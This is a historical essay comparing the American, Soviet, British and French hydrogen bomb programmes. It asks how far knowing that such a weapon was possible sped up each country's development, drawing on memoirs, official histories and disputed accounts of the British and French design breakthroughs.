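The committee had reasoned in 1949 that nobody could trust the weapon without exploding it. Supporters of the test could use this to argue that an untested design was of little use for deterrence or war. Hans Bethe, who knew the new design well, wrote in May 1952 that it ought to work in theory but was so complicated that failure "at one point or another would not be surprising". The device weighed 80 tons, and he expected that developing a usable weapon would take at least another year and a half after the test, so postponing the test would also postpone the weapon.

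They could also argue that the Soviet Union might be ahead and that its scientists would find the idea anyway. Edward Teller had told Fermi in October 1945 that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, Americans could only delay it "by some years". He meant this as an argument for going ahead, though someone who hoped for an agreement might have valued a delay of several years.

The panel's members were unsure whether to submit a report at all, and the question came up when Dulles visited Acheson on 2 September (Truman Library, 1952). They feared that a journalist might get hold of it. Acheson did not try to change the plan for the test, which had too much technical and political momentum behind it. According to Bundy, nobody asked Truman to delay Mike for the sake of an agreement. Some people did suggest waiting until after the election, but Truman thought this would let politics interfere with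 national security.

Bethe wanted a much shorter delay than the panel did. He suggested 15 November, to keep the test clear of the election, and thought a delay of two weeks or a month would hardly affect the programme.

### Whether the design was a lucky accident

Knowing that a weapon is possible helps a rival more when the rival is unlikely to find the idea soon without it. Suppose news of a test doubles the chance that a rival finds the design in any year. The expected wait falls from ten years to five if the chance was 10 per cent, but only from two years to one if it was already 50 per cent. How much testing Mike would help a rival therefore depended partly on whether the two-stage design had been found by luck or was something any good team would find.

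Bethe (1952), in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, told senior officials that the hydrogen bomb's design was largely an accident. Los Alamos could have tested any of three ways of igniting a small quantity of fusion fuel at Eniwetok in 1951. It happened to choose the one that used radiation, though many of its scientists preferred another, and that choice led Teller to think about fuel at high density. Stanislaw Ulam had meanwhile proposed using one fission bomb to compress material, but he wanted to make better use of scarce uranium and plutonium, not to build a hydrogen bomb. Teller then combined the ideas. Bethe thought that harder work would probably not have produced the invention sooner, and that nobody could predict whether or when the Soviets would make a similar one. Two years later, in the Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he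 called the American invention a stroke of genius of the kind "for which you cannot plan".

Teller disagreed in a written reply. He said it was hard to argue about how far an invention was accidental, especially for someone who had not made it. He called this one a "relatively slight modification" of known ideas. He added that participants at a conference in the spring of 1946, which Klaus Fuchs had attended and Bethe had not, had discussed compression by radiation. Teller thought the Americans had been slow because hardly anyone worked on the problem between 1946 and 1950, and he could not rule out that the Soviets were ahead.

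Bethe, Teller's critic, wanted to show that Los Alamos had worked as fast as it could, so he compared Teller's invention to the discovery of relativity. Teller wanted a larger programme, so he played down the invention's originality even though it was his own.

The Soviet record partly supports each of them. Soviet physicists found the same design within months of abandoning the Tube. But they had known of radiation compression from Fuchs's papers for six years without seeing how to extend the idea, which suggests that the step was less obvious than Teller claimed. News of the Bravo test may also have helped them, so their success does not reliably show what a team would discover unaided.

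Bethe's account does not imply that news of a test would double a rival's chances, as it does in the example. If harder work would not have brought the American invention forward, it might not have helped the Soviets much either. The news could still have helped by keeping them from giving up, which Bethe thought nearly any other group would have done after the calculations of 1950.

### York's alternative worlds

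In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the former Livermore director, asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and at first done exactly what it did. The Americans would have worked on better fission bombs, then started work on a hydrogen bomb after the Soviet test of August 1953. York described two versions of this scenario, which differ in how long the Soviets would have taken to develop a megaton-range bomb.

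| | Actual history | "Most probable" alternative | "Worst plausible" alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| US begins a full hydrogen bomb programme | Early 1950 | After August 1953 | After August 1953 |
| US tests a 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | By November 1952 | By November 1952 |
| USSR tests its layered bomb | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| USSR tests a two-stage bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

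The 500-kiloton fission bomb matters because it was at least as powerful as the Soviet layered bomb. On York's assumptions, the layered bomb's test in August 1953 would have brought the Soviets level with the Americans, but not ahead of them. The actual American programme took 33 months from Truman's announcement to the Mike test. At the same pace, a programme begun in August 1953 would have produced a two-stage test in about May 1956, six months after the Soviets in the worst plausible world and a year or two before them in the most probable one.

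York preferred the later Soviet date because he thought the American tests had given the Soviets both a stimulus and information. Without these, he expected them to need some more years to take such a large and novel step. He wrote when almost nothing about the Soviet programme was public, and later evidence suggests he overestimated the delay. Soviet physicists were looking for a two-stage design before Mike and probably learned little from its debris. If Bravo saved them at most a year or so, then without it they would have held their November 1955 test some time in 1956.

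However, York's scenario removes Truman's announcement of January 1950 as well as the tests. The Soviet government gave its orders less than four weeks after that announcement, so without it even the layered bomb might have come later than August 1953. With no American hydrogen bomb to match, the Soviet government might also have been content for longer with larger versions of the layered design. A Soviet two-stage test as late as 1957 is therefore still possible in York's scenario, but more because Moscow would have felt less threatened than because its physicists would have lacked proof that the design worked.

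### Whether the United States missed an opportunity

York thought that, in the best case, the idea for very large bombs might not have appeared until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, and that the two leaders might have agreed to control such bombs. He thought the chance of this was much less than even, but that the possible benefit justified a small risk.

Bundy accepted York's technical argument but rejected the political one. He thought no president could have escaped political harm if he had renounced the hydrogen bomb and the Soviets had then tested one. Bundy believed the real missed opportunity was Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which nobody developed into a test ban or put to Truman. He added that Stalin might well have refused a ban, and that a ban might not have lasted. Bundy had a personal connection with the question, as the panel's former secretary and a friend of Oppenheimer's.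 The historian Barton Bernstein also argued that the government had missed an opportunity.

There are good reasons for that doubt. By the autumn of 1952 the Soviet government had spent more than two years on a layered bomb that it planned to test in March 1953. A ban would have stopped that test and left the Americans with more fission bombs than the Soviets had, soon including one of 500 kilotons. The offer would have been somewhat more attractive in late 1949, before the Soviet government had ordered either type of hydrogen bomb, though Sakharov had already proposed the layered design.

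If the Americans had postponed Mike without reaching an agreement, the delay would probably have had little effect on the Soviet programme, since Mike did not lead Soviet designers to change course. If a six-month postponement had also delayed Bravo by six months, to September 1954, Soviet physicists would have waited half a year longer for whatever help Bravo gave them, and they might have found the radiation mechanism in that time without that help.

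## The British fission and hydrogen bombs

Britain tested its first fission bomb off north-west Australia on 3 October 1952, four weeks before the Mike test. British scientists had helped to build the American bombs of 1945, so they knew both that the weapon worked and how to make it. When they turned to the hydrogen bomb in 1954, they knew that the Americans had succeeded, but they had no American design.

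### A known design and no plutonium

The British government believed that a bomb was possible before Hiroshima. Andrew Brown writes that Britain was the first state to decide to acquire one, in September 1941, when Churchill and his advisers accepted the MAUD report. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the new prime minister, Clement Attlee, set up a small cabinet committee to examine whether Britain could build a bomb by itself.

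William Penney, who led the design work, and several of his team had been at Los Alamos. The physicist Norman Dombey and the military historian Eric Grove wrote in "Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff" (*London Review of Books*, 1992) that these men knew what to do and that the main problem was accumulating enough plutonium. Because they remembered design information and had tacit knowledge, learning from the newspapers that a bomb was feasible could add nothing to what they knew.

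British ministers had expected to keep sharing information with the Americans. In November 1945 Truman and Attlee signed a memorandum promising full cooperation, but on 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act. It made passing restricted nuclear information to any other country a crime, with death as the maximum penalty. While Congress was debating the bill, the authorities had arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union. After later spy scandals, British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before. The Americans restored a limited exchange in 1948, when they needed uranium ore that Britain had stockpiled.

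Britain therefore had ore and a design, but it still had to build an industry. On 18 December 1945 Attlee's committee approved a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, "with the highest urgency and importance". Ministers did not formally decide to make a bomb until 8 January 1947. The thirteen months between the two decisions probably caused little delay, because work on the plutonium could begin first. The first British reactor started on 3 July 1948, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*, and engineers built further reactors at Windscale to make plutonium for the weapons. Gowing (1974), in *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, traces part of the British work to Canada, where a pilot plant for separating plutonium succeeded after a crisis of confidence in Britain.

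Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, complained that the British programme was moving more slowly than the Soviet one and blamed the way it was organised. Civil Service rules kept salaries below those in industry, and the Treasury was slow to grant exceptions. After the test, the Royal Air Force received its first atomic bombs in November 1953, but the bombers to carry them did not arrive until 1955.

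Britain took seven years from Hiroshima to its first test. The Soviet Union, which had stolen papers but no Los Alamos veterans, took four. Knowing the design well clearly did not make a programme fast without plutonium, and feasibility knowledge alone saved almost no time. What Penney's team remembered from Los Alamos brought the test forward only if a team without those memories would have finished its design after the plutonium was ready. Their 1952 device was more advanced than the American bombs of 1946, which suggests they had time to improve the design.

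### From Mike to the decision of 1954

Mike proved that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but the British government did not order one for another twenty months. Aldermaston, the Berkshire laboratory where Penney's team worked, had considered more powerful weapons in 1951. John Corner, the head of its theoretical group, suggested a large fission bomb in the "megaton range", by which he meant anything above 500,000 tons of TNT. The air force preferred more bombs to bigger ones. After Mike, Cherwell pressed Penney to start work on a hydrogen bomb. But in December 1953, after the Soviet Union had tested its layered bomb, Churchill told President Eisenhower that Britain did not intend to develop a hydrogen bomb, since fission bombs would do for most targets.

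Churchill changed his mind within about six months. Norris (1992), in *Questions on the British H-Bomb*, writes that a speech by the American congressman Sterling Cole on 17 February 1954 impressed Churchill with the hydrogen bomb's magnitude. The Bravo test followed on 1 March, and Penney briefed senior officials and the chiefs of staff twice that month. A small group of ministers approved a British hydrogen bomb in June. The full Cabinet, annoyed that nobody had consulted it, agreed in late July. According to *The Nuclear Certificate*, the government kept the decision secret until February 1955.

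In the earlier model, the Mike test had already raised p, the belief that the weapon was feasible, almost to 1. The main change in 1954 was in V, the value of having the weapon. According to Peden (2009), a hydrogen bomb falling on a city could kill a million people, compared with 50,000 for an atomic bomb. Churchill told the Cabinet that Britain could not keep its influence as a world power without the most up-to-date weapons, and the head of the navy spoke of joining the "Allied H-Club". Norris writes that ministers were then more worried about American recklessness than Soviet aggression, and hoped that having the bomb would help them restrain Washington.

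Mike, at 80 tons, had shown that a large fusion explosion was possible, but not that anyone could make a usable bomb. The Castle tests of 1954, which began with Bravo, showed that a much lighter device would work.

Certainty that a hydrogen bomb was possible was probably necessary for the British decision, though not sufficient. Suppose V is 10, as before, but the programme is twice as great a burden on a smaller economy, so that C is 8 instead of 4. The government then needs p to be above 0.8. In 1949 the American advisers had put the chance of success at only somewhat better than even. The United States went ahead on those odds, but a government that needed 0.8 would have declined. Norris assumes that the British benefited from knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and this is the most likely way they did. The benefit cannot be measured in years, because the tests that proved the bomb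 was possible also made ministers want it.

### Three projects at Aldermaston

William Cook, an Admiralty scientist, arrived at Aldermaston in September 1954 to run the hydrogen bomb work. Cherwell had assured Churchill that "we think we know how to make an H-bomb". Penney disagreed, and his programme reflected his doubts, because it had three projects with different designs:

- Orange Herald was a large fission bomb with a little fusion fuel to boost it.
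- Green Bamboo was a layered bomb, similar to the Soviet device of 1953.
- Green Granite was meant to be a true hydrogen bomb, with separate stages.

The American tests did not narrow the choice for the British as Bravo had for the Soviet physicists. Soviet theorists had already worked on the alternatives for years and knew their limits, while Aldermaston was just beginning. Bravo had also yielded 15 megatons, far more than a large fission bomb or a layered bomb could produce, but the British government had asked for only about one megaton, and all three projects could hope to come near that. The Soviet test of 1953 made the choice harder, because it also showed that something called a hydrogen bomb could be built, but it worked on a different principle.

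Aldermaston also had practical reasons to keep several designs. By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on nuclear tests, which might take effect before Britain had a hydrogen bomb to test. Penney later described the large fission weapon as a "fall-back position". It would need a lot of uranium or plutonium, but he was fairly sure it would work.

### How the British found the two-stage design

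Penney proposed a three-stage bomb for Green Granite and called the stages Tom, Dick and Harry. Tom was a fission bomb whose radiation would compress Dick, a second fission bomb, and Dick would then compress Harry, which contained the fusion fuel. His colleagues were still unsure whether a hydrogen bomb needed one stage, two or three.

In June 1955 the theoretical physicist John Ward joined the laboratory to lead the project. Dombey (2020), in *John Ward*, recounts what Ward told him many years later. Penney explained that the American device had two stages, one fission and one fusion, but could tell Ward little more. Ward had to rediscover what Teller and Ulam had found. He was in the position Norbert Wiener described, working on a problem he knew had an answer, though he also had a piece of design information. He left after about six months, complaining that Penney would not listen to him.

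In January 1956 Henry Hulme, Penney's assistant for the hydrogen bomb, wrote a paper describing a design that still had three stages. Two weeks later Ken Allen explained how the fusion fuel would burn. By April the team had a two-stage design, recognisably the ancestor of the bombs that Britain tested in 1957.

Historians disagree about how much of this was Ward's work. Lorna Arnold, who wrote the official history, *Britain and the H-Bomb* (2001), had full access to Aldermaston's surviving records. By Dombey's account, she found that the theoretical physicists there had written 123 papers in 1955, none of them by Ward. She also met Ward, saw his sketches, and concluded that his concept was not the basis of the British bomb. Her colleague Kate Pyne later thought that he had "possibly" contributed the idea of compressing the fuel with radiation, but that the bomb was the work of a team.

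Dombey, a physicist, thinks that Ward did rediscover this idea, and with it the essential part of the American invention. His evidence comes partly from a conversation in 1992, when he showed Ward a draft article saying that a casing reflected the radiation on to the second stage. Ward shouted that it was not reflected, then calmed down and nodded when Dombey tentatively suggested a different explanation. Dombey inferred that Ward had understood the physics correctly. Dombey also cites a paper that Ward's collaborator Keith Roberts wrote in December 1955, just after Ward had left. He accepts that the two-stage principle came from Penney and that other people designed the bombs.

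A conversation 37 years later is weak evidence of what Ward knew in 1955. Ward's colleagues were still using three stages in January 1956, which counts against Dombey's account, though they may not have believed Ward. The documents cannot settle the question, because Atomic Archive's *Britain and the H-Bomb* (2004), a review of Arnold's book, notes that the records are poor and in some cases lost. On Dombey's account, one exceptional physicist who knew that a two-stage bomb worked needed only a few months to find the mechanism, while on Arnold's, a whole laboratory with the same knowledge took more than a year and a half.

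### What else helped

Aldermaston had inherited some ideas from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs and another member of the British team, Egon Bretscher, attended the American conference on the classical Super in April 1946, and James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, wrote a secret report on it the following month. The British thus knew of Fuchs's 1946 proposal to help ignite fusion fuel with radiation. Frank Close, whose biography of Fuchs was reviewed in the New Statesman (2019), calls this insight fundamental to the American, Russian and British designs and thinks Fuchs deserves to be called the grandfather of the hydrogen bomb.

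But the British had also inherited a good reason to ignore the idea of compressing the fuel. In August 1945 the British physicist Philip Moon took notes on Enrico Fermi's lectures about the Super, and a copy reached London. Fermi had concluded that compression made no difference to whether the fuel would burn. Dombey argues that Ward, like Teller before him, had to throw out Fermi's assumptions before he could make progress. Fuchs's proposal gave Aldermaston a starting point, and Penney's first sketch of Green Granite seems to owe something to it, but the physicists still had to work out why compression would help.

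British scientists also used debris analysis, with samples or data from three sources:

| Debris | How Britain obtained it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet layered bomb, August 1953 | The Americans shared intelligence | Which materials the Soviet designers had used |
| American Castle tests, spring 1954 | RAF aircraft flew through the clouds | Possibly, that the fusion fuel had been strongly compressed |
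| Soviet two-stage bomb, November 1955 | British analysis | That the bomb had two stages |

The first set may have done as much harm as good. According to the London Review of Books article, the set showed that solid fusion fuel and ordinary uranium were essential to the Soviet device, so Aldermaston urgently pursued a similar design. By then Soviet physicists had found the two-stage design and were about to abandon the layered one.

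Norris thought that debris from the Castle tests might have given the British clues and short cuts, and he noted that ministers approved the hydrogen bomb a month after the last of those tests. He was writing before the government released its files, and later evidence counts against his suggestion. Physicists at Aldermaston were still debating the number of stages in 1955, which they probably would not have been doing if they had worked out Bravo's design from its fallout in 1954. The RAF's samples could have contained evidence of the design without anyone at Aldermaston knowing how to interpret it.

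The debris of November 1955 was more useful, because it confirmed an idea the British already had, that the bomb should have two stages, while they were still considering three. Soviet scientists had put a rare uranium isotope in part of their bomb to help them measure its behaviour, and from its remains the British worked out that the device had two stages. This fits what British scientists told Hans Bethe, that they had got the idea from Soviet debris, but Penney had mentioned two stages to Ward in June, five months before the Soviet test, and Arnold found that by September he knew the bomb should have two.

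Dombey thinks Penney had probably picked up the two-stage principle on visits to Los Alamos. If so, Aldermaston got its most important clue from a remark by an American colleague, much as France reportedly got one from Cook a decade later. Dombey offers no record of such a remark, and the McMahon Act gave everyone involved a strong reason not to keep one.

All these sources supplied design information, and the first useful piece of it reached Green Granite at about the same time as Ward did. Britain is therefore a poor test of what a team can do when it knows only that a weapon is possible. But knowing that a hydrogen bomb worked affected how the British used the information, because a physicist who doubted that such a bomb was possible would have had little reason to prefer a rumour about two stages to Enrico Fermi's lectures.

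### The tests of 1957

Britain tested its first two-stage bomb on 15 May 1957 near Malden Island in the Pacific. Scientists first put the yield at half a megaton, and the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, congratulated Penney on the "first megaton weapon test". Within days the scientists had lowered the figure to about 0.3 megatons. Geoffrey Chapman's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*, published by RUSI and drawing on released files, shows that the minister responsible had already told the press the test was in the megaton range, and then advised that the government could not retract the claim. The government kept the true yield secret until 1993.

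Penney was less disappointed than the ministers. Compression by radiation had produced most of the energy, so the principle was right. He blamed "one stupid mistake", which he thought had reduced the yield by perhaps 100,000 tons. On 31 May the team tested Orange Herald, its fall-back. On 19 June it tested a corrected version of the two-stage bomb, but the yield was even smaller than the original's. Cook told the commander of the task force that they had not got it quite right and would "have to do it all again". By 25 July the commander had official word of another test. On 8 November a bomb with a simpler second stage exploded off Christmas Island with a yield of 1.8 megatons.

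The events of that summer resemble the example of the informed team, which treats each failure as a step towards the answer. Nobody seems to have taken the poor results of May and June to mean that a British hydrogen bomb was impossible, and the government approved another attempt within about five weeks. But Aldermaston no longer needed Mike or Bravo to stay confident, because its own measurements from 15 May showed that a British two-stage bomb worked, if badly. Foreign tests would have done more for morale if the first British device had failed completely.

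Dombey and Grove concluded in 1992 that none of the four British tests of 1957 was of a real hydrogen bomb, and that Britain first tested one in April 1958. The files have since shown that they were wrong about this, but right that the government had exaggerated. Their mistake shows how hard it can be for an outsider to judge what a test has proved when the government conceals the size of the explosion.

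### Whether certainty set the pace

The three countries can now be compared from the order to build a hydrogen bomb to the first success:

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government orders or announces the programme | January 1950 | February 1950 | July 1954 |
| Physicists reach a two-stage design | March 1951 | March to April 1954 | April 1956 |
| First two-stage test above one megaton | November 1952 | November 1955 | November 1957 |
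| Months from order to design | 13 | About 49 | About 21 |
| Months from design to test | 20 | About 20 | About 19 |

The last row hardly varies, although the Americans had no existence proof and the British had several. Turning the idea into a megaton explosion seems to have taken about twenty months, whatever a country knew about its rivals. The time taken to find the idea varied far more, and the British took longer than the Americans despite knowing that an answer existed. They had fewer resources. Aldermaston had 82 theoretical physicists in 1955 but, according to the London Review of Books article, hardly any computers, and none of its permanent staff could match Bethe, Fermi or Teller. Certainty may still have helped the British, but it did not make up for these differences.

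The prospect of a test ban explains Britain's hurry to build a hydrogen bomb better than confidence that the bomb would work. Atomic Archive's review of Arnold describes the programme as a race against such a ban, not one inspired by fear of the Soviet Union. A ban before Britain had tested its bomb would have left the country permanently inferior and taken away its best chance of regaining American cooperation, which the 1952 fission test had failed to restore.

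The prospect of American cooperation may have influenced the choice of design. Late in 1956 Penney stopped in Washington and learned that the Americans would share their secrets only if British scientists knew how to make megaton weapons. A large fission bomb might have satisfied the air force, but it would not have impressed Los Alamos. Penney's talks help to explain why the government paid for another two-stage test after June 1957, although it had just tested a fall-back. They cannot explain how Aldermaston found the two-stage design, because the team already had it when he visited Washington.

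The Americans judged the British by how much the British knew about weapon design. In October 1957, shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Eisenhower and Macmillan agreed that weapon scientists from the two countries should meet. The British explained their designs while the Americans listened, and a US general attended to make sure that the Americans did not say too much. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, recalled that the Americans were polite about the fission and boosted designs and became interested only when the British presented a two-stage design. Congress amended the McMahon Act the following summer, and Macmillan called the restored cooperation "the great prize". The two countries exchanged blueprints in September 1958. The first two-stage bomb to enter British service, in 1961, had a warhead based on an American design.

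## The French fission and hydrogen bombs

France tested its first fission bomb in February 1960 and its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968. French physicists had been among the first to work on the chain reaction, and every French government after August 1945 knew that a bomb could work. Yet France took nearly fifteen years from then to test a fission bomb, and it took longer than any of the other four countries to get from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb. If knowing that a bomb was possible saved a great deal of time on its own, France should have been quicker.

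### Nine years without a decision

In May 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris stopped publishing its results freely and took out three secret patents. In one, on explosive charges, the group foresaw uses in war as well as in mining, according to a history by CEA/DAM (2025), the weapons division of the French atomic energy commission (CEA). Early in 1940 French agents brought the world's entire stock of heavy water from Norway to France. *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys*, a thesis on the French scientists' wartime work, credits the group with a real lead at that point.

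The German invasion ended that lead. Two of the group took the heavy water to Britain, and five French scientists later worked in the Allied programme, several of them in Canada. One of them, Bertrand Goldschmidt, specialised in extracting plutonium and brought that skill to the CEA after the war. Another, Jules Guéron, told General de Gaulle in July 1944 how far the Americans had got.

Hiroshima shook de Gaulle, but he had known about the American project for a year. Raoul Dautry, a minister in his government, had been trying to restart nuclear research since March 1945. On 18 October the government created the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, with national defence among its purposes. The bombing may have brought its creation forward by some months.

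For the next nine years no government ordered a bomb. In *France's Nuclear Stance*, Journé (2011) lists the obstacles: governments fell often, colonial wars took the money, the public disliked nuclear weapons, and nearly all the CEA's scientists opposed military work. Joliot-Curie, the CEA's first scientific head, had close ties to the Communist Party and opposed a French bomb. The government dismissed him in 1950. None of these obstacles was doubt about whether a bomb would work. In the terms of the earlier model, p was already close to 1, but the governments of the day did not think V was greater than C.

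Meanwhile, France started its first reactor in 1948, and in July 1952 parliament voted 38 billion francs for a five-year plan that included two reactors able to make plutonium. Communist deputies tried to add a ban on nuclear weapons. Félix Gaillard, who had drawn up the plan, replied that it would be odd for France to rule them out on principle when so many countries were making them. He was using other countries' bombs as a reason to want one rather than as evidence that France could build one.

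Historians disagree about when France decided to build the bomb. In the CEA's conference proceedings, *La dissuasion nucléaire française depuis De Gaulle* (2025), Georges-Henri Soutou attributes the decision to Pierre Mendès France's government in 1954. Mendès France held a meeting on 26 December that backed a secret weapons programme, and three days later the CEA acquired a small weapons office. But his government fell the following February without having made a formal decision. Journé dates the real decision to November 1956, after the Suez expedition had exposed French weakness. In April 1958 Gaillard, by then prime minister, ordered the CEA and the armed forces to be ready to test from early 1960, and de Gaulle confirmed the order when he returned to power.

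Counting from 1954, the French bomb took just over five years, and counting from 1956, just over three. The Soviet Union took four years from setting up its Special Committee, and Britain took nearly seven from approving its plutonium plants. The comparison makes France look slightly faster than it was, because its reactors had been under way since 1952. Still, most of the fifteen years passed before anyone was told to design a weapon. During that time, knowing that a bomb was possible can at most have helped give the CEA its defence role and made the spending on reactors easier to justify.

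### Six years of refusals

The United States took a little over seven years to go from its first fission test to its first two-stage test, when nobody knew that a two-stage weapon was possible. France took eight and a half years, even though three countries already had hydrogen bombs when it started and China became the fourth in 1967.

The fullest account of the delay comes from Billaud and Journé (2008), in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*. Pierre Billaud coordinated the preparation of the first French fission test, then ran Limeil, the laboratory near Paris where the CEA designed its weapons, from 1962 to 1966. His dates divide the eight and a half years like this:

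| Period | Months, roughly | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 to January 1966 | 71 | The Defence Ministry refuses to fund hydrogen bomb research |
| January 1966 to April 1967 | 14 | De Gaulle demands a bomb and the designers look for one |
| April to September 1967 | 6 | The right design exists, but hardly anyone takes it up |
| September 1967 to August 1968 | 11 | The CEA builds and tests it |

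The ministry was paying for the war in Algeria and wanted fission warheads quickly for its bombers and missiles. When planning for missile submarines began in 1961, the CEA proposed a hydrogen bomb for them. The armed forces asked for a fission weapon instead, and de Gaulle endorsed their choice in May 1963. In 1962, a minister had mentioned 1970 as a possible date for a first hydrogen test. De Gaulle wondered whether it could be sooner, but remarked that such things took a long time.

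By January 1966 de Gaulle was no longer relaxed about the hydrogen bomb. "Are we going to let the Chinese get ahead of us?" he asked Alain Peyrefitte, the minister responsible, and gave him until 1968 to produce one. CEA/DAM traces de Gaulle's alarm to China's first fission test, in 1964. The Chinese had used enriched uranium, which France could not yet make in weapons quality, and he took this as a sign that they would soon have a hydrogen bomb. China's successful hydrogen bomb test in June 1967 increased the pressure on the French programme, but de Gaulle had already been pressing for a bomb for seventeen months.

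This looks like the threat effect, except that de Gaulle worried more about France's rank than its safety. He also believed that his successors would give up unless he left them a bomb that had worked. His prime minister, Georges Pompidou, gave him some reason to think so. In September 1966 Pompidou told Peyrefitte that France would stop at whatever level it had reached by 1970, and added, "What does it matter anyway?"

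### Failed designs and dismissed directors

The designers at Limeil had more to work with in 1965 than the Americans had in 1948. They knew that hydrogen bombs worked and which fuel they burned. They had powerful American computers and rough figures for the size, weight and yield of the American weapons at NATO bases. But they did not know how to make the fuel burn. Their first designs placed it right beside the fission material, where it heated too quickly for much of it to react. According to Billaud and Journé, it did not occur to them to separate fission and fusion into two stages.

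Few people were working on the problem. The main job of Limeil's fusion group was to improve fission weapons. Billaud organised meetings with outside scientists, but most were too busy or too new to the subject to contribute. In June 1965 the head of the group blamed the computer programs and asked for all the laboratory's computing time to write a new one. Billaud thought they lacked an idea, and replaced the group's head with a younger physicist, Luc Dagens. By the end of the year Billaud had concluded that the fuel had to be strongly compressed before it was heated. His colleagues, including Dagens, thought this was physically impossible, and he did not pursue the idea.

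De Gaulle visited Limeil on 27 January 1966. Billaud told him that a usable weapon would take at least four years and declined to promise a date for a first test. In the car back to Paris, de Gaulle asked whether they couldn't "hire capable people". Two months later Jean Berger, an expert on shock waves with little background in nuclear physics, replaced Billaud. In the spring of 1967 the head of weapons research was replaced too. His successor, Jean Viard, was also new to the field and spent five months assessing the state of the work.

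Dagens meanwhile developed two designs in which a very large fission explosion heated the fuel while compressing it. Fusion added little to the yield, and the devices were much too bulky to become weapons. The figures for American bombs should have made it clear that the Americans were using a different design. Soviet designers had drawn a similar conclusion from Bravo, but they already had a sketch of a two-stage bomb, whereas in 1966 the French had nothing better than Dagens's designs.

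Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible helped protect the French project. After the disappointing tests of 1966, nobody in the government suggested that the bomb could not be built, and the team kept its task, like the informed team in the earlier example. But because everyone knew it could be done, failure looked like incompetence, and de Gaulle and Peyrefitte blamed the scientists. The team lost two of its directors. Billaud, who was among those dismissed and so is hardly neutral, thinks that the threats and dismissals destroyed the trust people needed to share ideas. The earlier example leaves out this kind of harm.

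### Carayol's note

In January 1967 Billaud, now an adviser in Paris, wrote up his idea of compressing the fuel before heating it, though he did not know how to compress it. His report started informal discussions at Limeil, and during the same months an engineer named Joseph Crozier noticed an effect in some calculations that he could not explain. Bernard Lemaire, who headed another group, worked out that radiation was compressing the material. In early April Michel Carayol, a 33-year-old engineer in Dagens's group, wrote a short paper proposing the same two-stage radiation design that Teller and Ulam had found in 1951.

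Carayol found the solution about fourteen months after de Gaulle's visit, while the American physicists had taken thirteen months from Truman's announcement. Both counts are approximate because people in both countries had already been thinking about the problem, but the comparison shows no sign that knowing a solution existed made the French search faster.

Hardly anyone acted on Carayol's paper. Dagens said that it must work but went on with his own designs. Billaud found the proposal strange and did not react well to it, which he says he greatly regrets. Carayol was reserved, and his terse note did not explain why the proposal mattered. The people who had replaced the dismissed directors could not judge it for themselves. In early September Viard gathered some twenty scientists and engineers at Valduc, in Burgundy. Carayol was on holiday, so a colleague presented his design. Viard put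 three devices on the programme for the summer of 1968, two by Dagens and one by Carayol.

### What Cook told the French

By 1967 William Cook, who had worked at Aldermaston, was a senior scientist at the British defence ministry. At embassy parties in London he talked to the French military attaché, Colonel André Thoulouze. British analysts knew from the fallout of French tests that France was making little progress, and Cook told Thoulouze that the French should look for something simpler.

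On 19 September, two weeks after the Valduc meeting, Thoulouze brought more information to four CEA officials in Paris. Billaud and Journé describe it as very brief and purely technical, without outlines or precise calculations, but do not say what it was. One of the four officials, Paul Bonnet, immediately said that it matched Carayol's design. Two days later the CEA redirected its test programme to that design. It also planned a third device, in case the British had misled them.

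On this account Cook confirmed that one of the ideas the French were already considering was right, but supplied no new idea. Billaud thinks that without Carayol's paper the French would have had trouble understanding the message and might have taken it for a trick. An informant whose description matched what Carayol had found independently was probably telling the truth.

Billaud did not attend the meeting on 19 September and heard about it from Viard. He and Journé also do not date the earlier remark about simplicity. If it reached Limeil before April, it could have influenced someone there, though the participants who described that spring's discussions to Billaud do not mention it. Cook may also have given the French more information later. The CEA made one man its only contact with him, and shortly before the tests Viard told the teams, without giving a reason, to add a component to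 their devices. Billaud thought the component made no difference to his device.

Other versions give the credit elsewhere:

- CEA/DAM does not mention Cook in its account of the hydrogen bomb. It says that physics and laboratory work overcame the last obstacle, and tells this after China's test of June 1967. By Billaud's dates Carayol had the idea two months before that test.
- In 1996 the journalist Vincent Jauvert wrote in *Le Nouvel Observateur* that the French had stolen the secret. Billaud had told him that the British made the first approach.
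- Peyrefitte credited Robert Dautray, a physicist he had pressed on the CEA as its saviour and who arrived in May 1967. The publisher of Dautray's *Memoirs* (2007) presents him as the only major French scientist to answer de Gaulle's appeal. Billaud says that Dautray wrote nothing and stayed silent in meetings until the question was settled. It was Dautray whom the CEA then chose as its contact with Cook.

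Billaud has a stake in who gets the credit, since the idea of compressing the fuel first was his. But he credits Carayol with the decisive step, as do Lemaire and another colleague, Jacques Bellot, both of whom he quotes. The claim that the British approached the French also has some support from outside the laboratory. *Histoire secrète de la bombe atomique française* (2003), a review of a book with that title, mentions a British proposal to trade technical help for entry to the European Economic Community. Billaud too believes that this was the motive and that Cook had official approval. De Gaulle reportedly "almost had a stroke" when he heard, and he vetoed British entry anyway.

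### Knowing that a design works and knowing which one

The French had known since 1952 that some design for a hydrogen bomb worked. In September 1967 they learned which of their own designs would work. The two kinds of knowledge can contain about the same amount of information. Ord counts the first as a single bit, and picking one design out of three takes less than two bits. But the second kind is design information, even if it only confirms a design they already had.

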